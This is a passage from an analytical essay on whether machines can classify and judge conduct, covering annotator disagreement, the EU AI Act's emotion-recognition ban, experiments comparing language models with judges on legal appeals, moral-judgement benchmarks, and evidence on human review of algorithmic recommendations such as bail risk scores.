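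A platform that wants to remove toxic comments still needs somebody to evaluate them, because neutral labels such as the following two pick out different comments from the ones people mean by "toxic". The first applies to any comment that makes people leave the discussion. It might include a polite, accurate correction that drives away a group of conspiracy theorists, which few moderators would want to call toxic, and exclude a crude insult among friends that drives nobody away. The second applies to comments containing words from a published list, which would include those that quote an insult in order to complain about it. Moderators could use either label, but neither would identify the comments the platform wants to remove.

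### When trained people disagree about the label

Supervised learning needs examples with correct labels, and for thick concepts it is often unclear whose labels are correct. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, make this explicit in their notation. They represent a way of interpreting as a function

*f_b* : *I_b* → *M_b*,

where *b*, the "bearer", is the person or model doing the interpreting, *I_b* is the set of inputs that *b* can interpret and *M_b* is the set of meanings that *b* can assign. One annotator's function may map a tweet to "aggressive" while another's maps it to "not aggressive". A model trained on both annotators has a third function of its own, which may match neither. The notation has no place for a label without a bearer.

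A study of nurseries shows how much trained people can differ. In *Toward Automated Classroom Observation*, Ramakrishnan, Zylich and colleagues (2020) built a system to score classrooms on two 1-to-7 scales from an established observation method. "Positive climate" covers the "warmth, respect, and enjoyment" that teachers and children communicate, and "negative climate" covers the negativity they express, such as yelling, sarcasm or bullying. After two days of training and a reliability assessment, nine people scored 300 fifteen-minute video segments of classes of two- and three-year-olds.

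On the segments that more than one person scored, the coders' scores correlated with each other at only 0.38 for positive climate and 0.44 for negative climate, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Across all 300 segments, the machine's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.55 for positive climate and 0.63 for negative climate.

The study by Ramakrishnan and colleagues establishes that training and a detailed manual did not bring people to a shared standard, but not that the machine rated warmth more accurately than people did. The researchers treated the average human score as the truth, but most segments had only one coder, so that score was usually one person's opinion. The human and machine figures also come from different sets of segments. For negative climate, 243 of the 300 scores were 1, which leaves little variation to measure. The machine also sometimes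 made errors that the human coders did not, such as giving a 6 for positive climate to a segment that people had scored 2.

One of its smaller results bears on thick concepts. The manual lists smiling as a sign of positive climate, but a program that used only the average amount of smiling predicted the scores poorly. The correlation was 0.11, which could have been due to chance. Predictions improved when the system also analysed sound, other expressions and the whole image. The smile detector's mistakes may explain part of the failure, but the result is roughly what one would expect if "warmth" is not simply a total of things that a camera can count.

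### Accurate records and accurate readings

Officials who interpret an event also apply their own standards. For *Reading the Same Data Differently*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people under electronic supervision in China's community corrections system, most of whom wore GPS ankle tags, and 12 officials who reviewed monitoring records or decided how to respond to them. They distinguish *sensing accuracy*, whether the system recorded the location or time correctly, from *interpretive accuracy*, whether somebody drew the right conclusion from the record about what the supervised person did. For example, a tag may correctly report a lost signal, but an official may wrongly take it as tampering when the wearer was in an underground garage.

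The officials considered how far and for how long a person had strayed, whether the boundary was unclear, and whether he seemed to be heading home. They often overlooked a brief crossing or a single late return, but they could take repeated small delays as a sign of his "attitude or risk".

Whether a man missed his bus has a true answer, which a timetable or a witness might supply. But whether his three late returns show a bad attitude depends partly on how much punctuality one thinks he owes, and at that point interpretation has become evaluation. If two officials disagree about his attitude, "accuracy" is a misleading word for what separates them.

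The wearers could not see when officials had been lenient. Their screens generally showed records and outcomes but not the reasoning between them, so many thought the system was rigid and automatic even when an official had used discretion. Some came home much earlier than the rules required or gave up ordinary activities. Others stood near the edge of their zone to find out how far the GPS would drift, or took photographs to prove where they had been. They were trying to work out a threshold that depended only on the officials' judgement.

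These are recollections from interviews with people whom Meng and colleagues recruited through corrections channels, which may have made some of them cautious. The study cannot establish how often officials were lenient, but it does show that a mild policy can feel severe to people who cannot see it, and that the software's threshold may not be the one that determines what happens to them.

Explaining an event is harder than noticing it, even when nobody is to blame. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources on tools that watch machine-learning systems after release, for example to detect worsening predictions. They found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and investigation. The most frequently reported challenge, in 31 sources, was tracing a fault to its cause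 among interacting components.

Such counts show where researchers and companies have put their effort, not what machines can do. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or an approach, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine reported testing it in live use. Explaining a person's behaviour is probably harder than explaining a broken data feed, because people have motives and make excuses.

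### The EU's line between a smile and happiness

The EU's AI Act makes a legal distinction between detecting and interpreting. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour, to identify or infer their emotions or intentions. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, part of the Act's preamble, excludes the "mere detection" of obvious expressions, gestures or movements unless somebody uses them to identify or infer emotions. It also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

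The Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition under these guidelines, but identifying that the person is smiling does not.

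For the tagged man, "smiling" is a classification and "happy" is an interpretation. The distinction is clear in the software's output, but less clear when a person interprets that output. *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, considers what happens if a machine detects the smile and a person infers the happiness. The Act does not specify who has to make the inference. If only the machine's inference counts, an employer could avoid the ban by having the software report smiles and letting a manager infer happiness. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice dealt with a similar division of work by asking how heavily banks relied on the score, and a court could likewise ask how heavily the manager relied on the reported smiles.

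The ban also depends on the type of data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* says that it does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that it does cover inferring them from keystrokes. So the ban stops an employer from using software to infer a worker's anger from how she types, but not from what she writes.

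A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for emotion but not its employees', although both are on the same call. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* warns that the two can be hard to separate and that employers need safeguards to stop the software detecting employees' emotions.

*Recital 44*, another passage from the preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reasons for concern. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and one person may express the same emotion in different ways, so the systems are unreliable and may discriminate. The recital also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education. Better technology could make the systems more reliable, but a worker would still find it hard to refuse one, even if it read her feelings perfectly.

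The Act's distinction therefore has a sensible purpose, but it does not separate fact from value. Suppose a supermarket's cameras count how often each cashier smiles, and the manager cuts the bonus of anyone who smiles fewer than 40 times an hour. Nobody has inferred an emotion, but cashiers have still lost money because somebody decided that they ought to smile more and used software to apply that standard. The ban would cover software that inferred a pupil was bored, even if no teacher thought less of the pupil.

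### Choosing the values in advance

Defenders of automated classification can accept most of this and reply that the values belong to people. A legislature or an agency decides how bad each mistake is, defines the labels and publishes both. The machine then only applies them, much as a thermostat maintains a temperature that someone else chose. Sterkenburg likewise attributes the values in an algorithm to its engineers' choices, not to choices of its own. Rudner would not object either, since he thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements instead of making them unconsciously.

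This is a good reply for thresholds. A probation service could announce that it considers a missed breach nine times as bad as a false alarm, and anyone with access to the records could check whether its system flags cases with a breach probability above 0.1. Wearers would no longer have to find the margin by experiment. Some might go right up to it, but those in the Chinese study were already testing theirs.

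The reply works only if the right people make the choice. In Karaca's account, engineers weight each type of error according to how much risk the model's intended users can tolerate. A bank uses a credit model, but much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the applicant who is wrongly refused. Similarly, the probation service uses the tagging system, but the wearer goes to prison. Publishing the ratio of the weights lets people object to it, but does not make it fair.

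Making the choice only once is also risky. When the detector moved from a population of a million to one of a thousand, the share of correct flags rose from about 1% to 92%, so a policy of arresting everyone it flags could be defensible in the smaller population and outrageous in the larger one. Officials may also start using flags for a more serious purpose, and a threshold chosen when a flag led to a phone call is probably far too low if a flag now leads to jail.

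The reply is weakest for thick labels, because a published definition of "abusive" will probably contain words like "degrading" or "unreasonable", which take the same kind of judgement to apply. People can settle the examples they have seen, but the machine will also have to classify remarks unlike any of them. If it labels one of these "abusive" and the platform automatically suspends the writer, no person has evaluated that remark. Either the machine has evaluated it, or the writer has been penalised for abuse without anyone judging the remark abusive.

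## How good machine verdicts are and whether people accept them

The New York bail study could check predictions against what defendants later did, but no later event shows whether a man deserved a warning. Researchers have therefore tested machine verdicts in law on cases written so that the law favours one answer, and have mostly compared the machines' moral verdicts with other people's opinions.

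### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave a language model an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges. The case came from a real trial at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting war crimes committed by an army he had supported. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

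Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges an earlier appeal decision that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and gave others one that it was necessary, which favoured overturning it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character has no obvious bearing on what the prosecution must prove.

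Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, 25 times on each of the four versions. All 100 verdicts come from one model, so they measure how stable its answers are, not how verdicts would split across different models. The trial judgment averaged 164,000 words, too long for the model to take in, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent.

GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when the precedent favoured upholding the conviction. With the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld it all 25 times, but only about 40% of the judges did. With the unsympathetic defendant, every judge upheld it, as did GPT-4o in 24 of 25 runs. Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students, who followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as GPT-4o did.

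GPT-4o was less obedient to precedent than this makes it sound. When the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, it still upheld about three-quarters of the time, down from 98%. The precedent made a clear difference but usually did not decide the outcome. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because most real appeals fail. (The precedent was persuasive and not binding, so a judge could depart from it without breaking any rule.)

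They also tried to make the model decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. They then told it to decide as a *legal realist*, someone who thinks judges respond to morality and policy as well as to rules. It still upheld the conviction, and gave policy reasons for the outcome the precedent favoured.

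Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on other models and settings, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', although Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions still differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average. Sympathy affected the verdict in half of the repetitions where the model could read the whole file, once in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the subtle signs of the defendant's character. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the materials, in which those signs appeared only in documents that GPT-4o received in full.

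### A car accident

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman suffered severe injuries while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. The judges only had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

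Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which had a simple rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. The others were set in South Dakota, which had a looser standard that favored the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

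GPT-5, which OpenAI has also since replaced, gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy did not significantly affect the answers of GPT-5 or the judges.

The 52% combines two different results. Ten of the 13 judges applying Wyoming's rule followed it, but only 22 of the 48 applying South Dakota's standard gave the expected answer. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard required that answer, since judges applying it must weigh several connections to each state and may even be allowed to consider which state has the better law. If they are right, most of the judges' "errors" came in cases with no single correct answer, and GPT-5's perfect score on those cases shows only that it always interpreted the standard as the experimenters did.

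Many of the judges did make real mistakes. Of the 26 who gave an unexpected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states, because they looked at where each lived after the accident. The law looks at where they lived when it happened. (The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks.)

Dislike of the cap may explain some of the other answers. The judges applied it in 31% of cases, but the expected answers required it in 46%. In Wyoming, two judges should have applied Kansas law but refused, both citing a public policy exception. The sample is too small to confirm that judges were avoiding the cap, but this is plausible because the file described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail.

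Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 90%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%. GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard every time and Wyoming's rule never, apparently because it always favored the state where both people lived, so its score doesn't reflect random guessing. GPT-4o cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason in 7 of its 21 unexpected answers, while none of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned it.

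### Whether strictness is a virtue in a judge

The argument for the machine is easiest to make in the war crimes case. If two commanders gave the same help to the same army, it is hard to defend convicting only the one who sneered at the tribunal. A judge could perhaps treat later remorse as evidence of what a commander had intended during the war. But none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant could not answer it and an appeal court could not review it. Three of the 31 judges also reached a verdict that contradicted their own explanation, which GPT-4o never did.

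The realist argument against the machine is stronger in the car accident case. Legislators cannot foresee every case when they write a rule, so somebody has to soften it when it produces an injustice. In 2019, soon after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap on damages because it violated the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected such caps on various grounds. The judges who avoided the cap were therefore reluctant to apply a law that the court soon struck down, whereas GPT-5 applied it whenever the doctrine required.

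Someone who favours applying the law strictly could reply that the Kansas court changed the law openly, in a published ruling that others could criticise, whereas a judge who dislikes the cap and quietly picks another state's law avoids that criticism. On this view, the best judge would apply the law as it stands and say plainly when it is unjust. Neither experiment tested this, since both required only a decision and a short explanation.

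Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to law students "decisively" contradicts the idea that it judged better than the professionals. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most of us would not, but mainly because students have little experience of witnesses, lawyers and evidence. Novices can still do some things better than experts. A medical student may wash her hands more carefully than a surgeon, for example, so GPT-4o could resemble students and still have judged better than the professionals. The resemblance is also incomplete, since the students mentioned policy in 63% of their explanations and GPT-4o never did.

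A model can be consistent in its own verdicts and still disagree with other models, as the scores for the car accident show. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, finds that models also disagree over whether to advise breaking a contract, and concludes that choosing a model is itself an exercise of legal judgement. A court system that adopted a single model would treat similar cases more consistently, but whoever chose the model would be choosing a legal philosophy for every case.

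### What could count as the right answer to a moral question

Delphi, the AI system trained on people's verdicts on everyday situations, achieved 92.1% "accuracy" in 2021. Nautilus magazine pointed out that this figure came from people who rated Delphi's answers, so it measured how well the system reproduced moral opinion. Delphi classed it as okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same thing. Raters who shared that attitude would have marked both answers correct.

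A model's moral verdicts can match majority opinion and still be wrong. In 1958, a Gallup poll found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A model's verdict against such marriages would have been badly wrong, but it would have matched public opinion almost perfectly.

A test based on majority opinion can also hide improvement. Suppose most people are wrong about 5 moral questions in 100. A model that is right about all 100 will score 95%, the same as a model that copies the majority's 5 mistakes and adds 5 of its own.

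Even the degree of agreement is easy to overstate. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared how GPT-4o and an older model rated 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated, but ChatGPT's differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. It tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

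Correlation cannot reveal this kind of exaggeration, because it measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate the wrongness of three acts as 3, 4 and 5 and a machine rates them as 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect. But a platform that suspended users for anything the machine rated above 6 would suspend someone for the third act, which most people thought only moderately wrong.

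### Comparing a model with an ethicist

An expert might set a better standard than the majority. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

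This result is impressive, and the model is now old. But the study measured how good the advice seemed to members of the public, as the word "perceived" in its title indicates. They rated both Appiah's advice and the model's, so if he had given better advice that was less welcome, it would have scored lower.

People may also have been responding to the writing style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, an earlier study with GPT-4, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Volokh's test for an AI judge, which is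 whether its opinions persuade a panel, could also reward style.

### Looking for contradictions

Researchers can find some of a model's mistakes without knowing the right answer by asking the same question in two ways. Suppose an officer asks a model "Should we recall this man to prison?" and then "Should we leave him in the community?" If it answers no to both, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

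Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, first compared several language models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models had a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

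A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. Unlike the human participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the wording of the question could change a model's verdict even when the physical action stayed the same. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models tested as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all now several generations old.

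A model that answers no to both forms of a question contradicts itself, but a bias towards inaction is harder to call a mistake, because many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues similarly that anyone removing a model's biases must first decide which ones it should keep. For the tagged man, a bias towards inaction would mean fewer wrongful recalls and more missed breaches. Choosing that trade-off is a value judgement, like the one made in setting a threshold.

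Other versions of this test change a detail that should be irrelevant. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral choice. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand, because they relied on one way of presenting the options. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models with dilemmas that mentioned protected attributes. They found significant biases in all nine, although the models differed in which groups they favoured.

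A model can pass every test of this kind and still be wrong. One that always recommended prison would never contradict itself.

### Scoring the reasons as well as the answer

A model can give a correct answer for a bad reason, and a question may have several reasonable answers. In *NORA* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues, including the philosopher Seth Lazar, designed a test to account for both. Their model watches a short first-person video and must work out, without a list of options, what the person whose view it shows could reasonably do next. An earlier test based on similar videos was multiple choice. For a scene of someone mowing a lawn, its "correct" answer was about clearing up later and ignored the immediate danger of the mower.

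In NORA, each answer has to link facts to reasons and reasons to actions. For the man with the ankle tag, one chain might run from "the buses were on strike" to "he could not easily have got home" to "telephone him before sending a warning". People annotated 190 of the benchmark's 1,420 clips, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each, and a language model annotated the rest.

The main score combines three numbers between 0 and 1: *Q_A* for finding the reasonable actions, *Q_F* for finding the relevant facts, and *Q_S* for attaching the right facts and reasons to each action. The formula is

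*R* = (*Q_A* × *Q_F* × *Q_S*)^(1/3).

Multiplying the component scores makes it hard for high scores to make up for a low one. A model that scores 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.3 for support has an ordinary average of 0.70 but an *R* of 0.62.

Bad reasons still lower the score only a little. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasons in the human annotations with wrong ones but kept the actions and facts, the result scored 0.83. A reader who saw only that number might think the reasoning was good.

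The 12 models tested often found plausible actions and relevant facts, but they were worse at finding the full range of reasonable actions and at connecting each one with the considerations that supported it. GPT-5.4, which served as a candidate annotator, scored 0.55 against the human annotations. With the most explicit instructions, GPT-5.2 reached about 70% of GPT-5.4's score. Newer models have since overtaken both of these 2026-era results. GPT-5.4 also helped to check the human annotations, so they were not entirely independent of the models.

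Li and colleagues measure agreement with answers that people have reviewed and can inspect, and do not claim that these annotations are the moral truth. On 20 clips that two people annotated separately, agreement was 0.91 for reasons but only 0.61 for the action chosen. People may therefore agree about what counts for and against an action and still disagree about what to do, as the two officers did over the tagged man's missed bus. A test that accepts several answers handles this disagreement better than one that marks a single answer correct, but a service cannot use it to decide which officer to follow.

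### Dilemmas and rules

People may reject a machine's verdicts even when the verdicts are good. In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to an advisory role, or making it seem more expert, reduced the aversion somewhat but did not reliably remove it.

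Those studies predate ChatGPT, but knowing the source still affects how people judge advice. Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported in 2025 that people trusted a human moral adviser more than an AI one when the two gave identical advice. So people can prefer a machine's answer when its source is hidden but trust it less when they know a machine gave it. This need not be irrational, since someone may want advice from a person who can be held responsible for it, as Sparrow does.

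The kind of task also matters. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from *moral compliance*, which means upholding rules that somebody else has already set. The paper's example is a clothing company that has promised to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. An AI system that checks the company's suppliers looks for those that break this rule and does not decide whether forced labour is wrong.

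Across five studies, Nyilasy and colleagues found that consumers rated AI more positively than human agents in this role because they did not suspect the AI of ulterior motives. A human compliance officer, unlike a machine, might overlook a violation to please the sales department or protect a bonus.

The company that owns the machine does have motives, however, and can set the threshold for a violation so high that the system rarely finds one. People who trust the system because it has no motives may overlook the company's. The studies also concern consumers' opinions of companies, and a supplier who loses a contract because of the system might judge it differently.

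Rules and dilemmas are also harder to separate than the two roles suggest, because many rules contain terms such as "reasonable excuse" that take judgement to apply. Someone who approves of using a machine for compliance may not have agreed to let it decide what is reasonable.

People seem to judge an AI court partly by its procedure. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) found that ordinary people thought an AI judge less fair than a human one. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some versions, people rated the AI proceedings as no less fair than human ones.

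The gap had more to do with doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the judge understood the person's point of view. This is some evidence against Lord Sumption's emphasis on empathy when he predicted that people would accept an adverse decision more readily from a human being. But the study did not test his prediction directly, because the participants read about cases and had not lost one. If people worry mainly about accuracy, their attitudes could also change as they learn how well newer models perform.

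### What the results mean for the four positions

Some people deny that machines can make moral judgements, on the grounds that machines do not respond to reasons. Experiments can test part of this objection. Semler requires an agent's verdict to change when, and only when, the morally relevant facts change. GPT-5 met a legal version of this requirement in the car accident case, since its answer depended on the location and the doctrine and not on the parties' characters. The models that changed their moral choices when the options were relabelled did not meet it. No test score could establish that the outcome matters to the machine, as Smith requires, or that the machine has a life to answer for, as Sparrow requires.

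Those who would hand over judgement wherever machines do better now have good evidence that, in settled law, the best models apply a clear rule more reliably than judges working quickly and alone. On moral questions, the evidence mostly shows that people like what the models write. Howell's way of checking a judge would require evidence that a machine which handles easy moral questions well will also handle hard ones well, and none of these studies provides it.

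Some hold that accuracy does not give a machine the right to judge, and that view does not depend on any of these scores. The studies of acceptance measure only whether people think machine judgement is legitimate.

The people in these studies seem less worried about a machine that applies a rule than about one that settles a dilemma, even though applying a rule can involve interpreting what somebody did. This suggests a different division of work from the one some people want, where machines detect and people judge. The results might support letting machines do more than detect and classify when the rule is clear and the excuse is simple, but they don't support letting machines decide what the rule should be.

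The car accident also raises the question of whether a judge ought to apply an unjust cap, which a larger sample could not answer. Klerman and Spamann counted every departure from their reading of the law as an error, but a realist would count some of those departures as good judging. A realist could therefore accept every figure in the experiment and still disagree with them about whether GPT-5 or the judges had done better.

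## Whether human review keeps judgement with people

Institutions that use a machine's verdicts often require a person to approve them. Suppose the tagged man's probation service buys a system that reads the alert, the bus timetable and his record, and recommends either recall or no action. An officer has to approve each recommendation. A 98% approval rate could mean either that she works through each case and finds the system usually right, or that she stopped reading the cases months ago. If she has stopped reading them, the system is in effect making the judgement, even though she signs the form.

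### Noticing a cue and reading it correctly

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong alert, and an error of omission if she overlooks a breach because no alert came. Even a diligent officer can make these errors, because people who use a system that is usually right learn that checking it is usually a waste of time. Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they distrust machines.

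Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as what psychologists call signal detection, picking out a meaningful signal from background noise. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. This works only if a cue is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly.

Suppose there was a bus strike on the evening the man left his zone. If the system shows the officer only a map, it gives her no sign of the strike. If the strike notice is on the fourth of six tabs and she has sixty alerts to clear, she may not notice it. Or she may read the notice but wrongly dismiss it because she thinks he could have walked home in time. A better screen would help with the first two problems but not the third. For that, Gaube and colleagues suggest clear standards, training and feedback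 on how past decisions turned out.

Gaube and colleagues also list reasons why oversight fails even when the screen is good. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, explanations of a system's output don't guarantee that anyone understands it, and productivity targets can reward staff for accepting output quickly. An officer who spots a mistake still needs the authority and time to act on it. If she has responsibility without power, the arrangement creates only an "illusion of human control". They applied their framework to four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, but did not measure whether it reduced errors.

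A little arithmetic shows why even a careful reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no verdicts and gets a share *e* of them wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose an automated system gives 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong verdicts and overturns 2% of the right ones fixes 30 errors and introduces 19, leaving 39. If a better system gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, fixes 6 and introduces about 20, leaving 24 errors where the system alone would have made 10. To stay useful, she must overturn fewer right verdicts, and the easiest way to do that is to overturn fewer verdicts of any kind.

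The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrongful recall is much worse than a missed breach, she may be right to overturn several sound recall recommendations to catch an unsound one.

### What experiments find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what a reviewer does.

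The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
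| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two would have done better alone. Results varied widely between tasks. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

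This is awkward for human review as a safeguard. An institution has most reason to buy a system that is more accurate than its staff, but that is the situation in which the staff's corrections tend to do harm. Showing people an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference either. (Most of these experiments predate language models that can argue a case in prose, which might persuade reviewers more, for better or worse.)

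The experiments varied a great deal, and researchers chose tasks that suited a laboratory. In nearly all of them, the person and the machine each made the whole decision; only three divided the task between them. Those three showed a small gain, which could easily have been due to chance. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against asking people to double-check a machine that judges better than they do, but hardly any evidence about the arrangement Macnish favoured, in which a machine filters and a person decides.

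### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real decisions by judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. These judges saw an algorithm's risk assessment and recommendation before deciding, and they often overrode the recommendation. The New York judges studied by Kleinberg and colleagues never saw the model they were compared with.

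A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people has not made a worse prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. For defendants below a given risk score, they looked at how misconduct varied between stricter and more lenient judges, and extended that trend to estimate the misconduct rate if all those defendants had been released.

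Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference probably came from how they used information that the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been violent while on release.

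A court would struggle to let only those judges override. Finding them took a large study of outcomes, and they resembled the other judges in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Officers who judge whether someone deserves a warning can't be sorted this way, because there is no outcome to check that verdict against.

The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they cannot easily claim they were pursuing another legitimate aim. Anyone who wants to keep the typical judge's power to override needs a reason that justifies the additional missed court dates and arrests. A defendant might be entitled to a hearing before someone who can answer for the result, which may be a good reason but does not depend on the judge catching the machine's mistakes.

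### Finding out whether agreement is deference

Changing the machine's recommendation while keeping the facts the same can show whether reviewers judge for themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not simply learning more about the defendant.

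Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, she can point out that the algorithm recommended release. This differs from automation bias because a judge could follow the recommendation to protect herself even if she doesn't believe it. Better training about the algorithm's limits would do little to change that.

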